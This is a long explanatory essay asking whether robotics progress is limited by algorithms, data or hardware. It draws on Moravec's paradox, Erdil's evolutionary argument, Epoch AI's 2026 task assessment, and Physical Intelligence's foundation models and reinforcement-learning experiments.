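# Is robotics progress limited by algorithms, data or hardware?

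## The question, and what robots can do in 2026

Robots have become cheaper, faster and more agile over the past few years, but few of them do useful work outside places set up for them. Roboticists disagree about why. Some blame algorithms, meaning the methods robots use to learn and the software that controls them. Others blame a shortage of data, since nobody has a record of physical work as large as the body of text that language models learned from. Others think the hardware is not good enough, especially the hands.

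Some forecasters expect automated AI researchers, systems that do the work of a human machine-learning researcher without human help, to "solve robotics" soon after they arrive. Whether this forecast is right depends partly on what limits robotics. Such systems would help a great deal if the obstacle is algorithms, because most of the search for better learning methods is done on computers. They would help much less if the obstacle is data or hardware. For example, testing whether a gearbox will last five years takes a long time, even for a very capable researcher.

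### How a robot picks up a cup

A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper is told to pick up a cup from a table. A camera photographs the table many times a second, and sensors in the arm measure the angle of each joint. The images and joint angles go into the policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. In current robots, the policy is usually a trained neural network. One common kind is the vision-language-action model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describes it as a policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to arm motions. The model takes in the images with the words "pick up the cup" and outputs a short sequence of joint movements. Actuators, usually electric motors with gearboxes, then move the joints.

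So far the robot has touched nothing, so its mistakes are easy to correct. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the next image shows the error and the policy can fix it. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, acting and sensing again closed-loop control, and it is harder than it sounds. In an experiment with robot dogs at Anthropic, people steering by hand learned with practice to nudge a beach ball gently back to base. Claude wrote a program for the same job that got the dog behind the ball and could knock it towards base, but controlled the pushes poorly.

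The robot must then close its fingers with enough force to keep the cup from slipping, but not so much that a paper cup crumples. The fingers may hide the cup from the camera when the view matters most. A person would feel the cup slip. Some robots have tactile sensing, which measures pressure, shear and slip at the surface, but many don't. Dancing avoids most of these problems because "the floor doesn't do anything," as the head of one robot startup told Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter. Roboticists therefore distinguish locomotion, which is moving about, from manipulation, which is handling objects with a hand or gripper. They call a task contact-rich if success depends on the forces during touch, as in inserting a plug or turning a key. Deformable objects such as cloth, cable and food add a further difficulty because they change shape as the robot handles them.

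In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations, which people often supply by teleoperation, controlling the robot in real time. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error to increase a score. Much of this happens in simulation, where a robot can fail repeatedly without damaging anything. A policy that works in simulation usually does worse on a real robot, and this drop in performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

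### What it means for one factor to bind

Suppose a robot arm drops one cup in three. A better learning method might fix this, and so might another thousand demonstrations, or rubber fingertips that sense when the cup is slipping. Each of these could help the same robot at the same time, so the question of what limits progress needs to be more precise.

The binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the factor on which a little more effort would now speed progress most. For example, a laboratory might have a robot that inserts a plug in 60 of 100 attempts, and another million dollars to spend (the numbers are invented). Spending the money on algorithm research would raise successes to 75, spending it on demonstrations would raise them to 70, and spending it on a better gripper would raise them to 65. Algorithms are then the binding constraint, though data and hardware also limit the robot. A year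 later, with the better method in place, more research might add two successes per 100 attempts and a better gripper ten, which would make hardware the binding constraint.

Let the success rate be f(A, D, H), where A, D and H are the effort spent on algorithms, data and hardware. The binding constraint is the factor with the largest partial derivative, meaning the one where an extra dollar would raise the success rate most if the other two were held fixed. How the three factors combine matters as much as these derivatives. If f equalled the smallest of the three, extra effort on the other two would be wasted, as extra flour is when a baker is short of eggs. If f were closer to a sum, a laboratory could make up for a shortage of one factor with more of another.

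Real robots show much of the second pattern. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the Humanoid Olympics, a list of 15 manipulation tasks, and within about three and a half months the startup Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. Holson had expected spreading peanut butter and inserting a key to require force sensing, but the company's robots had no force sensing. "You just throw more video demonstrations at it," he said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The data made up for the missing hardware imperfectly. According to Understanding AI, the robot succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task.

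Better hands and easier objects also reduce the need for sophisticated algorithms. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) describe a Berkeley robot that positions planks for a simple IKEA shelf. The last plank has purpose-built handles, which they interpret as a workaround for weak grasping. Better learning methods, in turn, reduce the need for data. The company SkildAI first trains its models in simulation on many kinds of robot body. It claims that less than an hour of human demonstration was then enough to teach plant watering, though it has released very little footage.

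Better software alone can sometimes improve a robot's performance. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra language model controlled robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let the model adjust movement speeds and send several commands without waiting for a new AI response each time. The same model succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts, the time fell to 4 minutes, and the average processing cost per attempt fell from about $164 to $13. Ten attempts are few, but control software was evidently the limit on that task, since the improvement required neither a new arm nor new training data.

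Today's bottleneck only partly determines the forecast. Automated researchers might add thousands of researchers' worth of effort, not just one more unit, and nearly all of it would go to algorithms. The forecast therefore also depends on how long better algorithms can keep substituting for data and hardware before the gains run out.

### What "solved" could mean

Someone who calls a task solved may mean only that a robot has done it once, and videos establish that at most. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* warns that a clip may show the only success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet handle. A factory manager would want the robot to work reliably, shift after shift, in a site prepared for it. The Hindustan Times observes that building a robot that does a task once is much easier than building one that does it hundreds of times a day for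 years.

In the most demanding sense, robotics progress means getting robots to do any manual job in any place. *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (McCormick and Beard, 2026) describes this hope as the "Giant Leap" view that, with enough computing power, data and researchers, robots will "walk into any room and do whatever they're told." McCormick and Beard consider it the predominant view in the industry. Beard runs the robot maker Standard Bots and has staked the company on the opposite view.

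The same study could be cited as evidence that robotics is "mostly solved" or "hardly begun," depending on the meaning chosen. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rates the physical tasks in American jobs by how controlled the surroundings must be for a current robot to do them, from E0, which the robot cannot do, to E3, unstructured places such as streets. It finds that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks. But El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that 49.8% of physical tasks fall in E1, surroundings built for the machine, such as assembly lines, and 26.3% fall in E0. Robots can do only the remaining 24% or so in less prepared surroundings. They compete with human labour on cost for just 0.3% of job tasks.

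People who disagree often answer different versions of the question in this way. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* argues that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do all the cognitive work people do, could learn to operate most machines, much as a person given the controls becomes passable within hours. This claim is about control and assumes suitable actuators. It could be right even if Understanding AI is also right that the remaining challenges will take many years and maybe decades, because those challenges include the cost of making and repairing robots, safety near people, and working for hours without a breakdown.

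Sunday Robotics, a Californian maker of home robots, has proposed a standard, called a "Solve," for such claims. According to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026), a company would have to state what the robot can do, where the company tested it, and how much extra training or human help each new setting requires. The standard is sensible, but most announcements would not meet it.

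### Epoch AI's assessment of February 2026

Rivière and Denain assessed how reliably, how fast and at what cost the best available robot does each of 14 tasks, and whether the skill carries over to new places and objects. They excluded robots that follow scripts or that people steer remotely, which include most of the world's industrial robots. They sorted the tasks into five categories.

| Category | What it means | Tasks |
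|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills exist, under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects such as keys; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities work in controlled surroundings | Sort packages on a conveyor; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
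| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Pick and place varied items; inspect and survey underwater |

Two of the four deployed tasks involve no handling of objects, and a third, food delivery, is mainly navigation. Small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be 10 centimetres off as it crosses a room, but not as it reaches for a glass. Only the fourth task, warehouse picking, consists mainly of handling objects. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows and picks items from books to bags of Skittles, works at close to human speed on each operation and requests human help in the rare cases it can't handle. In interviews, roboticists said that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. No published count supports that figure, but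 companies would be unlikely to keep paying for machines that fell far short of it.

The high success rates reported for plugging in cables come from jobs where the robot can easily reach the ports. One research team's robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each, and the Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. No robot has attempted the full task inside a PC case, where the space is tight and the view is poor. In laundry, success rates are lower for harder items. DYNA Robotics ran a robot for 24 hours on more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate, while Physical Intelligence reports 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

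Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not regard speed as the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Those longer hours make up for most of the lost speed only at the faster end of the range. In 20 hours, a robot working at a third of human speed does about 6.7 hours of human work, nearly a full shift, while one working at a tenth does only two. Speed matters less in a home, where few people mind how long a robot takes to fold laundry while they are out.

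They think the main bottleneck is transfer, which means succeeding with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Physical Intelligence's robot opened a lockbox and a door with a key, but it oriented the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had practised on those same locks. Understanding AI found the same weakness in a robot deployed in a pharmaceutical warehouse. The Chinese company Galbot had to retrain the robot for every new item, and it took about 40 seconds to move each box from shelf to chute.

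Laundry and tidying were the exceptions. A later Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. It is a robot foundation model, a large network that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. Rivière and Denain consider such models the most promising route to better transfer. Their diagnosis of poor transfer does not by itself favour algorithms, data or hardware, because any of the three might cause it.

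### What has changed since

The strongest new claims concern homes. In July 2026 Sunday announced that its wheeled robot Memo had folded laundry with 99.1% success in homes it had never entered, using garments it had not been specifically trained on. The company counts this as its first Solve, and says that vacuuming, fastening zips and making coffee do not yet qualify. In September the humanoid maker Figure published a harder test, described in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Its robots attempted whole tasks (tidying living rooms, folding towels, making beds) in 30 unfamiliar homes and succeeded in 56% of trials. A version without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9%. Both companies measured their own robots. If the results hold up, transfer to new homes has improved markedly since February for a few chores,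 but a robot that leaves almost half of them unfinished is still some way from being useful.

Factories have moved more slowly. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen Kuavo humanoids in a Chinese bearing workshop had handled over 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98%. They take 35 to 40 seconds per load, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. They had run for only around 1,000 hours in a year. Even if that figure is per robot, it averages under three hours a day.

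Most larger deployments are still only planned. The British firm Humanoid plans to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots in the German supplier Schaeffler's factories by 2032, with the first rollout due between December 2026 and June 2027, according to TimesLIVE's *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026). The logistics company GXO aims to deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). More than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in the Hindustan Times.

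Few people expected general language models to become good at controlling robots. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that users soon found it could steer a robot arm directly by specifying positions for the gripper, although it paused for seconds at a time between movements. By late November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra ranked above every model designed for robots in an index of robot-control systems published in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground. On the hardest tasks of a benchmark with real robots, the best language model finished one in ten, taking about 30 minutes and costing about $115 per completed task. Playground calculates that it would finish nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continued, and about a quarter at the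 pace of the previous two years. The faster projection deserves more caution because it extrapolates a full year from less than three months of progress.

A test in simulation shows in more detail what these models lack. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put nine of them in charge of a virtual humanoid with three-fingered hands, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice episodes per task and then faced ten new scenes. In the navigation task, every model walked the robot to its goal in every episode without moving a package, and most played the full melody on a toy piano in most episodes. When they succeeded in carrying a box to a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms and never closed the fingers around it. In 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, and none of them got any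 laundry into the washing machine.

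## Moravec's paradox and what it predicts

The language models played a melody on a toy piano but got no laundry into a washing machine, which fits a pattern that roboticists noticed decades ago. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that matching "the skills of a one-year-old" at perceiving the world and moving through it was very hard, and perhaps impossible. Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others made similar remarks in the 1980s, but the paradox was named after Moravec. People now put it more bluntly, saying that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa, and often cite it as a reason to expect robots to lag far behind other kinds of AI.

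### Moravec's explanation

By 1965 computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, and *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the results as a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The gap remained two decades later. Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could build only a complicated and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

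Moravec thought evolution was the reason. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are still bad at it. We don't notice this because everyone we know has the same strengths and weaknesses. The weakness is easier to see when people are compared with computers at arithmetic. William Shanks spent years calculating pi to 707 digits by hand and got every digit after the 527th wrong. He finished in 1873, and in 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits.

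He also tried to estimate how much computing power the old skills require, starting from the retina, which detects edges and motion before passing signals to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, set out the arithmetic. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second:

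100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

Matching the retina would take about one billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion. From 1960 to 1990, the computers that AI researchers used ran at about one million, a thousandth of the speed needed to match the retina. Their speed stayed at that level because budgets shrank as fast as the price of computing fell.

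Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain is shaky. His own estimate had been ten times lower when he scaled up by number of neurons instead of volume. In a 1998 exchange about Moravec's work, Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is unusually specialised tissue, and his own rough count for the cortex was a hundred times higher than Moravec's figure. Even if Moravec was wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, the robots of the 1980s had far less computing power than he thought they needed.

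### One observation, several bottlenecks

Other researchers explained the same clumsy robots differently. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that AI lacked theory. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy joked AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. The economist Hanson (1998) suggested in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that many fields of AI might be short of knowledge, in which case faster computers would not necessarily help. Moravec replied that computing power was "the pacing factor" under the circumstances of the time. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, and that intuition requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed.

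Speech recognition shows how hard it is to separate the effects of hardware and data. Moravec counted it among the fields that advanced as computers got faster. But *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* describes how the Sphinx II program of 1992 also learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. The program could not have learned without these recordings, however fast the computer.

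A shortage of computing power can no longer fully explain the limits of robots. Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots to arrive around 2000 to 2010. He thought they would run at a billion calculations per second and be able to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. Single chips now far exceed that speed, but in February 2026 Epoch AI still placed cooking simple meals in the earliest category of research.

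Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, blames robots' poor dexterity on a lack of data. In A3's *Marketing's Paradox*, he equates the data behind large language models to 100,000 years' worth, and nothing similar exists for physical skills. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* likewise attributes the shortage of general-purpose robots to a lack of physical experience, and explicitly not to hardware.

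In another interview, *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, Goldberg offers a different explanation. A sentence is a single string of words, but an object in space has three coordinates for position and three for orientation, and a hand adds perhaps 20 more. The number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. This can't be the full explanation either, because humanoid robots dance well, and dancing also requires coordinating many joints at once.

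The paradox is also consistent with the view that hardware could be the limit. A one-year-old has soft, sensitive hands as well as a brain. Moravec wanted lighter batteries, motors and frames for his robots, and considered a three-fingered hand the best then available. We can't tell from robots' clumsiness alone which of these shortages matters most.

### Erdil's version

Erdil (2024) tries to turn the paradox into a forecast in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for Epoch AI. Erdil accepts that evolution matters but doubts that a skill's age alone explains its difficulty. Basic communication, for example, is very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do.

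Erdil first estimates the brain's computing power. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing is worth roughly one arithmetic operation, the brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, similar to one Nvidia H100 chip. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion (10<sup>9</sup>) seconds, so "training" an adult brain takes 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Leading AI systems match or exceed this, and they learn from much more data. Erdil attributes any difference in performance to computing power, data or algorithms. Since the brain has no advantage in the first two, he concludes that it must have better algorithms, at least for the tasks that people still do better.

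Erdil thinks evolution supplied these algorithms by producing a brain that is good at learning, and that each person then has to do the learning. At one byte per synapse, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which he puts at 400 megabytes (at two bits per pair it would be nearer 750). Either figure is less than a hundred-thousandth of what the brain holds, so the genome cannot specify the strength of each synapse. It can specify only the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts. If this is right, Moravec's description of the brain as encoding a billion years of experience is misleading, because the genome has no room for a detailed record of it.

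Evolution would have refined the learning algorithms most for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. Abstract reasoning is too recent. Communication is old, but being good at it gave an animal little advantage while its companions were bad at it.

Erdil proposes identifying the tasks that evolution has refined by looking at the gap between the best people and the median person after equal training. The gap is small for the tasks evolution has refined most, because nearly everyone is close to the limit. We tend to call these tasks easy because nobody around us is much better at them than we are. A large gap, as in mathematical research, suggests that evolution has done little to refine the task and that AI will catch up sooner.

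He therefore expects AI to first take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science (including AI research), software engineering, art forms such as novels and music, and much of what senior managers do remotely. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later because their work requires dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists mostly work face to face, but he doesn't expect this to protect their jobs, which make few demands on perception or movement.

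*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied a similar scheme to about 19,000 tasks in the US government's database of occupations. It rated management, science and engineering as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed. An AI model scored the tasks on criteria that Schaal took partly from Erdil, so the results don't confirm Erdil's theory.

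Erdil calls his picture speculative. Its weakest step is the inference that people have better algorithms than AI systems, which depends on the AI systems having more data. They do for language, but this is doubtful for handling objects. Physical Intelligence taught its robot to turn a sock inside out with 176 examples, about eight hours of data, while a one-year-old has spent several thousand waking hours looking at and grabbing things. A robot that learns less than a child might have a worse algorithm, or it might have had less practice. This is consistent with Erdil's own rule, because he expects AI to automate tasks sooner where it can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

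### Is the paradox true?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. Choosing the sample is difficult because the tasks that attract attention are those that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as playing soccer or searching the web. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, and programmers solve them without attracting much notice. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices, and most serious researchers avoid them.

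This selection could create the paradox even if how hard a task is for people were unrelated to how hard it is for machines. In an invented example of 400 tasks, 100 fall into each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Half the tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and so are half the tasks that are hard for people. Without the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every task that is easy for people is hard for machines.

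The suspicion is older than Moravec's book. Newell (1983), one of the founders of AI, called the idea a "myth" and traced it to a split between research communities. AI researchers had taken up problem-solving and left recognition to others, and they regarded recognition as intellectually shallow.

A few studies provide partial tests of the paradox, and they contradict its simple version. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested five AI models on long computer tasks. The models did badly on 76.3% of the tasks predicted to be hard for people, 57.4% of the medium ones and 44.4% of the easy ones. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) found that within a family of puzzles, such as mazes or Sudoku, the puzzles that were harder for people also tended to be harder for AI models. The average correlations between people and models ranged from 0.59 to 0.72, about as high as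 those between models.

There were exceptions of the kind Moravec would have expected. Many of the easy computer tasks that models failed required close timing between seeing and acting. *CogToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about other people's minds, found that models and people mostly did well on the same tasks, but models scored below 30% on some tasks where the human experts always agreed. None of these studies involved robots, and the puzzle study compared puzzles of the same kind, whereas Moravec compared different kinds of skill. The studies show that tasks that are harder for people are often harder for models too, but they don't show that this holds for physical tasks, such as those in a kitchen.

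Researchers' selection of interesting problems also doesn't explain away the trouble robots have with housework, because people want someone else to do the laundry whether or not researchers find it interesting. The famous contrasts are real, but Narayanan's objection is a reason not to use a list of them to predict how hard the next task will be.

### Vision, running and picking up a can

Moravec named perception and mobility as the skills that machines lacked, and machines have since made great progress in both. Recognising objects in images was once a standard example of the paradox, but performance improved sharply around 2012, when researchers began training deep neural networks on graphics chips. Narayanan notes that most of the scientific ideas behind this advance already existed when *Mind Children* came out. In 1991, however, Moravec listed neural nets and massive parallelism among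 the fads that produce simple demonstrations and then stall on real problems. He was partly right about the bottleneck, since the method needed much faster hardware, but anyone who used the paradox in 2011 to predict slow progress in vision would soon have been wrong.

Running improved even more abruptly. At the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres. A year later, a robot ran it in 8.86 seconds according to Understanding AI, or 8.64 according to *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* (Fung, 2026). Either time beats Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds.

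Robots' success at running is hard to reconcile with the evolutionary explanation. Animals ran long before human hands evolved, so running should have been among the last skills robots mastered. Erdil's measure has the same problem, because the best sprinters are less than twice as fast as many fit adults. Strong motors explain some of the robots' speed, but balance at that speed is a skill evolution should have refined. A better explanation is that a track is predictable and developers can use simulation to train robots to run. Narayanan makes a similar distinction for reasoning, where AI first did well in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, and struggled in open ones. He also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. The ability of general language models to steer robot arms, which few people expected, is some evidence for his view.

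Yet how hard a task is for people remains a poor guide to how hard it is for robots. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that robots capable of backflips still struggled to climb stairs or grab a glass of water. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics." A backflip impresses us because few of us can do one, but picking up a Coke can, which looks trivial, is very difficult for a robot.

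The paradox is therefore a reason not to judge a robot by how hard its task would be for a person. A robot's backflip is weak evidence that it can clear a table, and a toddler's ability to pick up a can is no evidence that robots will soon do it reliably. But the paradox is no basis for forecasting how long robotics will take. Object recognition took off about 24 years after *Mind Children*, humanoids outran the best human sprinter after 38, and dexterous handling is still unsolved. A reader in 1988 could not have used the paradox to predict the order or timing of these advances.

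Erdil's ordering has the same limit. If he is right, AI will automate much of AI research before it can replace plumbers, as forecasts that robotics will be solved quickly also assume. The delay could still be two years or thirty, depending on what robots lack and how much of it the automated researchers can supply.

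## The case that algorithms are the limit

In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls robotics "primarily an ML [machine learning] algorithms problem." He once took seriously the objection that slow progress in robotics would limit AI's effect on the physical world. He now considers robot hardware "well on its way to being solved" and expects robotics to delay that effect by a few years at most.

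Aschenbrenner accepts that robots are short of data, but he thinks researchers can work around the shortage more easily than they can fill it. They would need cleverer training methods, such as starting with a model already trained on text and images and then adding simulation and reinforcement learning. He also expects AI systems to do the work of perhaps 100 million researchers. The few years of delay in his forecast would be spent solving the remaining machine-learning problems, testing robots in the physical world and building the first robots in large numbers.

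His passage on robots gives no figures for how good the hardware is or how far current methods fall short, so the evidence has to come from people who build robots. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, agree with him that robots lack intelligence more than hardware. But they consider experience on real robots essential for reinforcement learning, and don't expect simulation alone to be enough. Hausman said the company has to create its own datasets. Physical Intelligence makes models and leaves most of the robot-building to others, so it has a commercial interest in the view that intelligence is the main thing robots lack.

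Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, is more optimistic. He told The Economist that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, existing AI will be able to chain them into complex tasks. He expects that in less than two years, a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. This forecast depends on robots soon becoming dexterous enough, which is the point in dispute.

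### How a robot foundation model learns

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best-documented examples, a model from Physical Intelligence. The model's training starts with a vision-language network that has already learned from images and text on the web. The network can recognise a teapot and connect it with the word, but it has never controlled a robot arm.

Physical Intelligence then trains the network to produce movements, using data that include tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and several kinds of robot. A second, smaller part of the model generates the movements. It starts with random numbers and refines them over several steps into a smooth sequence of joint positions, similar to the way image generators turn random noise into a picture.

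The model outputs these positions in short sequences, called action chunks, because it is too slow to compute them one at a time. The robot's arms take a command every 20 milliseconds, but the model needs 100 to 150 milliseconds to produce an output. By the time it had produced a single command, the arms would have needed five to seven more. Longer chunks give the model more time, but may make the robot slower to react when something slips.

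The model is then fine-tuned on teleoperated demonstrations of one task. This stage needs much less data than the previous one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 402*, reports that 1 to 20 hours were enough for π0, an earlier model that Physical Intelligence released openly. The broad training beforehand seems to help. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute study that compared a pretrained model with single-task models over 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly every task.

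Up to this point the robot has only learned to imitate. Physical Intelligence says imitation makes it fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half the time, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. One reason is that small errors compound. If the gripper ends up a little to the side of where any demonstrator held it, the model has no example of what to do next, and its next movement may be worse. Imitation also gives the robot no way to become better than its teachers.

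### Practising on real robots

Amin and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes a person takes over the controls to correct a mistake. The robot loses one point for every time step and many more for a failure, so the fastest success gets the best score.

The score for a whole attempt doesn't show which movements helped. To find out, the researchers trained a second network to look at the scene and estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished. They then calculated what each short stretch of movement gained:

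advantage = steps left before − (steps taken + steps left after)

Suppose the network estimates that a half-folded shirt needs 100 more steps (the numbers are invented). The robot makes a fold that takes 10 steps, and the new estimate is 80. The advantage is 100 − (10 + 80) = 10, so the fold saved time. If the robot had spent those 10 steps crumpling the shirt and the new estimate were 95, the advantage would be 100 − (10 + 95) = −5.

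Training then labels each movement good if its advantage is above a threshold for that task, and bad otherwise. The policy learns to produce the kind of movement that matches the label it receives, and when deployed it always receives the good label. This lets it learn from failed attempts, which most simpler methods discard or nearly ignore.

The researchers tested the method on a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers and three cameras. The robot made espresso, assembled cardboard boxes and folded laundry. After practising, the model more than doubled its successes per hour for espresso and for a mixed pile of laundry, and its failure rate fell by about half. Success rates were above 90% on everything except the mixed laundry. In another test, the robot had to fold T-shirts with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often failed. After two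 rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

One comparison is unusually direct evidence that algorithms matter. The researchers gave two established reinforcement-learning methods the same T-shirt data, some of which their own method had helped to collect. Both methods struggled to improve on the model that hadn't practised. Since the robot and the data were the same, only the algorithm can explain why the researchers' own method did better. But when they kept that method and removed the robot's unaided attempts from its data, performance fell, so more experience also helped on this task.

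The experiment is weaker evidence of transfer to new settings, because the researchers collected the practice data in the same setting where they tested the robot. They do report that the robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The method still needs people to judge the attempts, correct some of them and reset the scene.

A better researcher couldn't easily shorten the time robots spend practicing. Each round of box assembly used 960 attempts, which would take 160 hours of robot time if every attempt ran to the ten-minute limit. The computing for a round averaged about 200 chip-hours across the experiments, which a few hundred chips could in principle finish in an hour.

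### Benjie Holson's household tasks

*Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* lists four weaknesses of robots that learn by teleoperation: no force feedback at the wrists, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. Most of these are hardware limitations, either in the robot or in the equipment people use to teach it. Benjie Holson, who designed the games, chose tasks that he thought would force roboticists to overcome these weaknesses, and allowed the robot ten times as long as a person would take. He expected that the hardest tasks would take roboticists a year to 18 months to solve.

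Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt at tasks in five categories, each with a bronze, silver and gold medal. The company fine-tuned its existing π0.6 model, using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks.

| Category | Hardest task completed | Why not gold |
|---|---|---|
| Full body | Gold: open a self-closing door and go through it | |
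| Laundry | Silver: turn a sock inside out | The gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve |
| Tool use | Gold: unlock a door with a key | |
| Fingertips | Silver: use a dog poop bag | The gripper couldn't peel an orange without a tool |
| Wet handling | Gold: clean a greasy pan | |

Some counts put the company's total at 11 tasks instead of ten, probably because they include the orange, which the robot peeled with a metal tool, against the rules. The robots succeeded only 52% of the time, but the average attempt got 72% of the way through the task, so failed attempts got a little over 40% of the way on average.

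The strongest support for Aschenbrenner is how much the robots did without the hardware Holson had expected them to need. Instead of force sensors, they had cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers. Holson told Scientific American that the cameras showed the rubber on the fingers bending, or a knife pressing into a slice of bread, and the model could estimate the force from that. In *Humanoid robot olympics*, Holson had also doubted that most robot hands could make the sliding motion he uses to open a dog bag, but Physical Intelligence's robot, which has a simple gripper, separated the edges of the bag and pulled it on.

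The 52% success rate also understates what current algorithms can do. The company didn't use reinforcement learning on these tasks, and says it could have done more to raise the success rate. On the hardest laundry and espresso tasks, practice through reinforcement learning cut failures by about half. If it did the same on these tasks, the robots would succeed about three-quarters of the time with the same arms and grippers.

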